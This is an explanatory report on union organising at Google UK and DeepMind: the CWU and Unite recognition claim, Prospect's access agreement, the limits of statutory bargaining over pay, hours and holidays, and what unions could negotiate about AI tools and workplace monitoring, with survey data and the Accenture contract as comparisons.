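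The questions Unite answered for Google staff in 2024 give a better idea of what worried undecided staff. They covered whether everyone in the same role would earn the same, whether the union would expect staff to strike and lose pay, whether signing the petition could lead to dismissal, how unions were connected to political parties, and why staff needed a union when Google already had its own staff forum. DeepMind staff may well have similar doubts, and a campaign about military contracts does not address most of them.

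### How Prospect's agreement affects the DeepMind claim

The two efforts involve different unions at different stages:

| | Prospect | CWU and Unite |
|---|---|---|
| Aim at this stage | Access, to recruit staff | Recognition, to negotiate for staff |
| Staff concerned | "Google UK's employees" | About 1,000 at DeepMind |
| Google's response | Agreed, announced on 2 November | Refused on 19 May, then held talks |
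| Role of the CAC | None announced | Application made on 12 November |
| Next step | Sessions with staff | CAC decides whether to accept the claim |

Google has not said that the Prospect agreement excludes DeepMind, so it has given no reason for an exclusion. Google UK received the recognition request for DeepMind's staff, which suggests that the company may employ them and that the agreement could cover them.

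If the agreement does exclude DeepMind, the most likely reason is the recognition request from the CWU and Unite, which could have given Google grounds to refuse Prospect access there. Google may also have wanted to avoid adding a third union for staff who were already arguing about two, though both explanations are inferences.

#### Access to other Google staff

Prospect's agreement could make it harder for the CWU and Unite to reach Google staff outside DeepMind, but only if it turns out to be a statutory access agreement. The CAC would then have a reason to refuse the CWU or Unite access to the same staff.

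This would be an awkward result for the CWU and Unite, which had been organising across Google for two years before Prospect's deal. They could still recruit through their existing members, online or outside the offices, and Google could choose to let them into the offices too. But Prospect would be the union that staff met at work, and people who want to join a union may not care much which one they join.

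If the CAC accepts the CWU and Unite's recognition claim at DeepMind, the separate access rules for recognition claims will let the two unions meet staff in the proposed unit, so they do not depend on the general right of access. This applies whatever Google has agreed with Prospect.

#### The recognition claim

Google has not recognised Prospect, so Prospect's access agreement, whether statutory or voluntary, does not block the DeepMind claim. The CAC will still look at the CWU's and Unite's membership and the bargaining unit they proposed.

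Recognition of Prospect, however, could obstruct a claim by the CWU and Unite. According to the Central Arbitration Committee, a voluntary agreement with another union can be an obstacle to accepting a claim even if it covers only one worker in the proposed unit. The new protection against deals with non-independent unions would not help the CWU and Unite, because Prospect is independent.

In theory, Google could recognise Prospect for a group that included some DeepMind staff before the CAC accepted the application from the CWU and Unite. There is no sign that it plans to. Google would have to start bargaining with Prospect to avoid bargaining with the CWU and Unite, and Prospect would have to agree to a deal that damaged the other two unions' campaign. The tactic would no longer work once the CAC had accepted the application.

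A more ordinary risk is competition for members. If Prospect can recruit at DeepMind, anyone who joins it instead of the CWU or Unite will not count towards those two unions' membership. This matters little if they are comfortably above 100 members, unless they hope to avoid a ballot by signing up half the unit. Prospect members could still vote for the CWU and Unite in a ballot. People can also belong to more than one union, and the 2024 petition included a request for anyone in both Unite and the CWU to say so, to avoid counting them twice.

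The scope of Prospect's agreement might also come up if Google disputes the bargaining unit by arguing that it manages all its UK staff together and that DeepMind should not have a unit of its own. If the agreement excludes DeepMind, the unions could cite that exclusion in reply. If it covers everyone, Google could cite it as an example of a company-wide arrangement. Neither point would be likely to decide the case, because letting a union visit several offices is much simpler than negotiating pay for everyone in them.

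Prospect's agreement may affect opinion more than the legal position. Google could tell DeepMind staff that the agreement shows it can work with a union. The organisers could reply that Google agreed to let Prospect visit but refused when two other unions asked to negotiate.

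## What a union could negotiate on AI, monitoring and jobs

Stan reported that Prospect wants a say over pay, flexible working and how Google rolls out AI if the company recognises it. If the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) ordered Google to recognise the union, Google would have to negotiate over pay and the parts of flexible working that concern hours. It could probably refuse to discuss most uses of AI.

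### Pay, hours and holidays

When the CAC orders recognition, the 1992 Act defines collective bargaining as "negotiations relating to pay, hours and holidays". The April 2026 changes that made recognition easier to win did not add AI to that list.

The employer and the union can agree to negotiate over other subjects, before or after the CAC declares the union recognised. Prospect could therefore win a ballot at Google, negotiate over pay for a year and then ask to add AI, but Google could refuse.

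It isn't always obvious what counts as pay, hours or holidays. After the CAC required the airline Jet2 to recognise the pilots' union BALPA, the two sides disagreed about whether those terms covered rostering. BALPA went to the High Court in August 2014, and a judge ruled that Jet2 had to negotiate about rostering only in the limited respects it had already conceded. The Court of Appeal allowed the union's appeal more than two years after BALPA first went to court, according to Employment Cases Update's *British Airline Pilots Association v Jet2.Com Ltd* (2017).

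A roster decides when a pilot works, so it is fairly clearly connected to hours. Prospect could try a similar argument if Google used software to set on-call rotas or to calculate the performance scores behind bonuses. It would have a weaker case over an AI coding assistant, which might change an engineer's daily work without affecting salary or hours.

If Google refused to discuss an AI assistant, Prospect could still bargain over the assistant's effects. For example, if it let a team do twice as much work, the union could ask for higher pay or a shorter week.

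The definition partly covers flexible working. Start and finish times count as hours, but a right to work from home concerns the place of work, so Google could argue that the definition excludes it.

Job cuts are not on the list either. Google would have to consult a recognised union about collective redundancies, but it would not have to reach agreement. According to Brightmine's *Statutory trade union recognition (1)*, an older guide, employers must also consult a union about training if it was recognised through the statutory procedure. Prospect could use this to raise retraining for staff whose work AI is taking over.

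### What Prospect can do with access alone

At its sessions in Google's offices, Prospect can ask staff which AI tools they have to use, whether software tracks their work and what they would like to change. It can publish the answers and use them to recruit, but Google doesn't have to respond.

Prospect can also tell people about legal rights they already have. The Department for Business and Trade summarised them in July 2026, when it opened a consultation on workplace monitoring. An employer needs a clear purpose and a lawful basis for collecting data about staff, and must assess the risks first if the monitoring is intrusive. If software alone makes a decision with a serious effect on someone, that person can put their case, ask for a human to intervene and challenge the result.

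A decision counts as fully automated unless a human is meaningfully involved. Suppose a company's software ranked its staff, and a manager dismissed everyone in the bottom 5% without looking at their work. Those dismissals might still count as fully automated, even if the manager signed the letters. Prospect could help a member challenge the dismissal, but it could not make the company negotiate over the ranking system.

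Staff can also act collectively without union recognition. Under regulations from 2004, an employer must set up arrangements to inform and consult employees if 2% of the workforce asks. Google has about 7,000 UK staff, so about 140 would need to ask, while a union would need 700 members to seek recognition for the same group. Prospect could use its visits to explain the procedure.

The result would be consultation, which is much weaker than bargaining. The department described existing duties to consult as "procedural and situational" and said they do not generally cover the routine adoption of workplace technology. Google might also argue that its own staff groups already provide this consultation.

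### Google's staff groups and European Works Council

In the statement on the access agreement that Kelly quoted, Google did not name its "internal employee representative groups" or say who chooses their members or what the company has to tell them. If Google set the groups up voluntarily, it can probably change their remit or stop consulting them.

The European Works Council has a firmer basis. EU law requires companies that operate in two or more member states to have a works council if employees ask for one. Google agreed to its council in 2024, after more than three years of negotiation with European employee representatives. UNI Europa, a federation of service-sector unions, called it the first such agreement at the company.

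Because Britain and Switzerland are outside the EU, the employees' negotiators had to persuade Google to include them. Jonathan Hayward of Unite, who advised the negotiators, called their inclusion "a significant breakthrough". Unite helped to create one of Google's existing channels while also organising Google staff for recognition.

Google staff elect the council's members, who need not belong to a union. The company must inform and consult them about decisions that could affect jobs or working conditions at European level. Google would probably have to consult the council if it planned to use an AI system to assess performance across Europe, but it might not have to for a trial confined to King's Cross.

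The council has a right to be consulted, but it cannot stop a decision or negotiate a UK pay rise. UNI Europa said that unions would keep pushing for collective agreements in each country.

| Channel | Who represents staff | What Google has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal groups | Employee representatives | No specific duty announced |
| European Works Council | Members elected by staff | Inform and consult on European-level decisions |
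| Prospect with access only | Prospect, for individual members | Let the union meet and message staff |
| Prospect recognised by CAC order | Prospect, for the bargaining unit | Negotiate over pay, hours and holidays |
| Prospect with a wider agreement | Prospect, for the bargaining unit | Negotiate over the agreed subjects, which could include AI |

Google argues for keeping things as they are because, it says, its culture is built on "respectful, direct dialogue". The company did not elaborate, but the argument has some force on AI. If an engineer tells a manager that a new tool is producing bad code, the team can stop using it by the next day. Formal talks over every update would be slow. The department raised a similar difficulty about monitoring software, which companies often introduce through pilots and small extensions, making it hard to say when consultation should begin.

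Unions reply that staff need a voice independent of the company. In its response to the government's consultation, the TUC cited a 2020 Prospect survey of 7,500 members, in which more than 70% of respondents had "no confidence" in how their employers involved them in decisions about technology. The survey is weak evidence about Google in particular, since it is six years old and Prospect's members work in many industries.

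Direct dialogue probably works well when staff and the company want the same thing, such as a tool that produces better code, but less well when their interests differ. An employee who objects to the use of AI scores in a redundancy exercise may not want to tell the manager who is choosing whom to dismiss.

### What technology workers told Prospect

Prospect's most detailed evidence comes from its *Tech Workers Survey, Autumn 2025* (2025), which covered just over 250 technology workers in August 2025, most of them Prospect members. Of these workers, 68% said their employer encouraged them to use AI, and half felt pressured to. Only 27% thought their employer had effective systems for governing AI, while 44% disagreed.

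Six in ten respondents also thought AI was displacing more entry-level technology jobs than it created, and about three-quarters saw it as a threat to the quality of the industry's work. Far fewer (18%, or roughly 45 people) said their own employer was using AI to justify a hiring freeze.

Opinion on AI's usefulness was less negative. Respondents split 38% to 38% on whether it was making the industry more productive, and slightly more said it benefited their own work than said it didn't. These answers are probably more out of date than the ones about governance, because the tools have improved a great deal since August 2025.

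Prospect itself recommended caution in interpreting the results. Its branch for technology workers had 3,000 members at the time, most of whom did not take part. Even a random sample of 250 would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, and this sample was not random. People who join a union and fill in its survey may well be unhappier at work than their colleagues. The sample did lean towards large companies, which makes it slightly more like Google's workforce.

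When Prospect asked what its technology branch should work on, half the respondents put pay and benefits in their top three. "Worker voice", which included union presence and whistleblowing, came second. AI was not a separate option, so the ranking doesn't measure how much it mattered to them. But the results suggest that a union limited to pay, hours and holidays could still bargain over much of what these workers cared about most.

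The survey also offers some support for Google's view. In it, 54% of respondents agreed that they had a voice in decisions about deadlines and workload, while 31% disagreed.

A larger survey, Prospect's *Work, equality & employment rights survey* (2026), drew 5,821 responses from across the union's membership early that year, including about 640 from people in IT and telecoms. In that group, 71% had received guidance from their employer on using AI and 41% had received training. Nearly a third reported misleading output from AI, and about a fifth reported unfair or shifting expectations of their performance. If those expectations affected pay, that complaint would be the easiest to bring into statutory bargaining.

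#### Monitoring

In the 2025 survey, 30% of respondents said their employer used digital tools to monitor their activity or attendance. Prospect (2022) surveyed 376 technology workers, including non-members, and put the figure at one in five. Monitoring may have increased, but the two samples were different. Other estimates for UK workplaces range from 20% to 85%, according to the Department for Business and Trade. The range is probably this wide in part because researchers define monitoring differently. For example, one survey might count a security badge that records when someone arrives, while another might not.

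On 9 November 2026, a week after it announced the Google agreement, Prospect published a news item on monitoring. It said monitoring ranges from keystroke and screen tracking to measures of productivity and performance. The union has a role on the government's advisory panel on AI and the future of work.

Under the union's data policy, set out in Bectu's *AI and tech at work*, employers would need workers' consent to collect any data about them, and workers would own that data. Google would find that hard to accept in full, because it needs some records, such as security logs, whether or not each employee agrees. A ban on particular kinds of tracking would be a more realistic demand.

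#### The Tech Workers' Charter

Prospect launched a charter for the technology industry in March 2023. Members of the Scottish Tech Workers' Network drew it up over a year of meetings, surveys and conversations, according to Prospect's *Tech Workers' Charter* (2023). Many of Scotland's technology companies are start-ups with too few employees for union recognition, so the charter was partly a way to set standards at companies where a union could not negotiate them.

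The nine rights in Prospect's *Tech Workers Charter* include clear pay grades, flexible hours, a right to switch off and limits on clauses that stop people from joining a competitor. Under the charter, workers would also own their personal code by default and could withhold their labour from projects "of widespread ethical concern", much as the DeepMind campaigners want. The charter mentions neither AI nor monitoring. It dates from when AI tools were just starting to spread at work, so Prospect may want to update it before using it as a list of demands at Google.

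Only about three of the nine rights (those on pay grades, switching off and flexible hours) fall clearly within pay, hours and holidays. Google could decline to negotiate over most of the others even after losing a recognition ballot.

Prospect took up AI more directly in June 2024, when its conference voted to campaign for workers' involvement in decisions that affect them. The union also called for a "Just Digital Transition", in which new jobs replace those lost to technology (Prospect, 2024). This is a demand on the government, since no single employer could deliver it. Some of the union's members have already negotiated over data and automation at work, according to Computer Weekly, so the subject would not be new to its negotiators.

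### The Accenture contract

A small group of workers who write and edit Google's online help pages in the United States already has a union contract that restricts monitoring. Their employer is the contractor Accenture. The Alphabet Workers Union, which organises staff and contractors at Google and its sister companies in North America, negotiated the contract, and the workers ratified it in December 2024.

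The contract bans Accenture from using software to monitor keystrokes and mouse movements. It also sets up a committee where managers have to consider workers' views on software tools, according to Fortune's *Google contract staff reach union deal banning keystroke monitoring* (2024). Tahlia Kirk, a member of the union's bargaining committee, said this should help curb the misuse of AI. But managers only have to consider workers' views in good faith, so they can still introduce a tool that workers oppose.

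Some American unions have won stronger terms. At ZeniMax, a video game company owned by Microsoft, management must notify the union and negotiate before it deploys new AI tools, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). Journalists at Politico took management to arbitration for introducing inaccurate AI tools without their union's permission, and management dismantled the tools. Prospect might find that result harder to copy, because British collective agreements usually bind the two sides "in honour only", which means they are not legally enforceable.

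The table lists the main terms of the Accenture contract and shows whether Prospect could make Google negotiate over similar terms if the CAC recognised the union. The answers are estimates because no court has ruled on these examples.

| Term in the Accenture contract | Could Prospect insist on negotiating it? |
|---|---|
| No keystroke or mouse monitoring | Probably not, unless the data affected pay |
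| Committee on software tools | Probably not |
| Guaranteed remote work | Probably not, because it concerns place |
| Six weeks' pay when jobs are cut | Arguably, as pay |
| 30 days' notice of layoffs | Probably not |

Prospect would therefore probably need Google's agreement even to discuss the ban on keystroke monitoring, the best-known part of the contract. Any ban Google agreed to would protect staff best if it also became part of their individual contracts, because they could then enforce it themselves.

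The contract came too late for most of the workers who had voted for a union. In June 2023, 118 workers voted, and Google laid off all but 40 soon afterwards, according to Alphabet Workers Union-CWA's *Google Help Workers Ratify Collective Contract With Accenture* (2024). Only 26 were left when the contract was ratified.

Google did not sign the contract, which a spokesperson told Bloomberg was "a matter between them and Accenture". The US National Labor Relations Board had ruled that Google's parent company, Alphabet, was a joint employer of these workers and had to bargain with them, but Alphabet refused. The union agreed the contract with Accenture while it continued to press Alphabet to negotiate.

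It is unclear whether the contract is still in force two years later. Neither the union's announcement nor Bloomberg's report gave an end date. The unit had only 26 people, so another round of cuts could have left the contract covering hardly anyone. The union's leaders had hoped it would become a template for other contracts at Alphabet. Stan reported that the union's members were still rallying for job protections in July 2026, so the wider workforce had evidently not won the security it wanted.

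### A possible duty to consult on monitoring

British staff may gain a say over monitoring without a union contract. Before it came to power, Labour promised that employers would have to consult and negotiate before introducing surveillance technology, "with a view to agreement", with a union or with elected staff representatives where there was no union. The Department for Business and Trade consulted on how to proceed between July and September 2026, and set out three options:

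- **A statutory code of practice.** Staff could not bring a claim just because an employer ignored it. But if someone won a related case, such as one for unfair dismissal, a tribunal could adjust the compensation by up to 25%.
- **A legal duty to consult and negotiate.** Employers would have to hold genuine talks before introducing monitoring, but would not have to reach agreement. Tribunals could penalise an employer that skipped the talks, probably without blocking the technology.
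- **Guidance with no legal force.** This would be the easiest to update and the easiest to ignore.

The department said it might also do nothing if the evidence did not show a clear problem. The government was still considering the matter on 3 December, judging by the headline *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools* (Hodge, 2026).

Even the legal duty would apply to only part of what Prospect wants to discuss. The department's definition covers tools that collect or analyse information about workers, or help to make decisions about them. That would include software that scores an engineer's output, but not an AI system that simply does some of the engineer's work, although the latter might be a greater threat to the job.

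The duty could also strengthen Google's own staff groups. If Google had not recognised a union, it might be able to meet the duty by consulting elected employees. Prospect would then have no guaranteed place in the talks, though its members could still stand for election.
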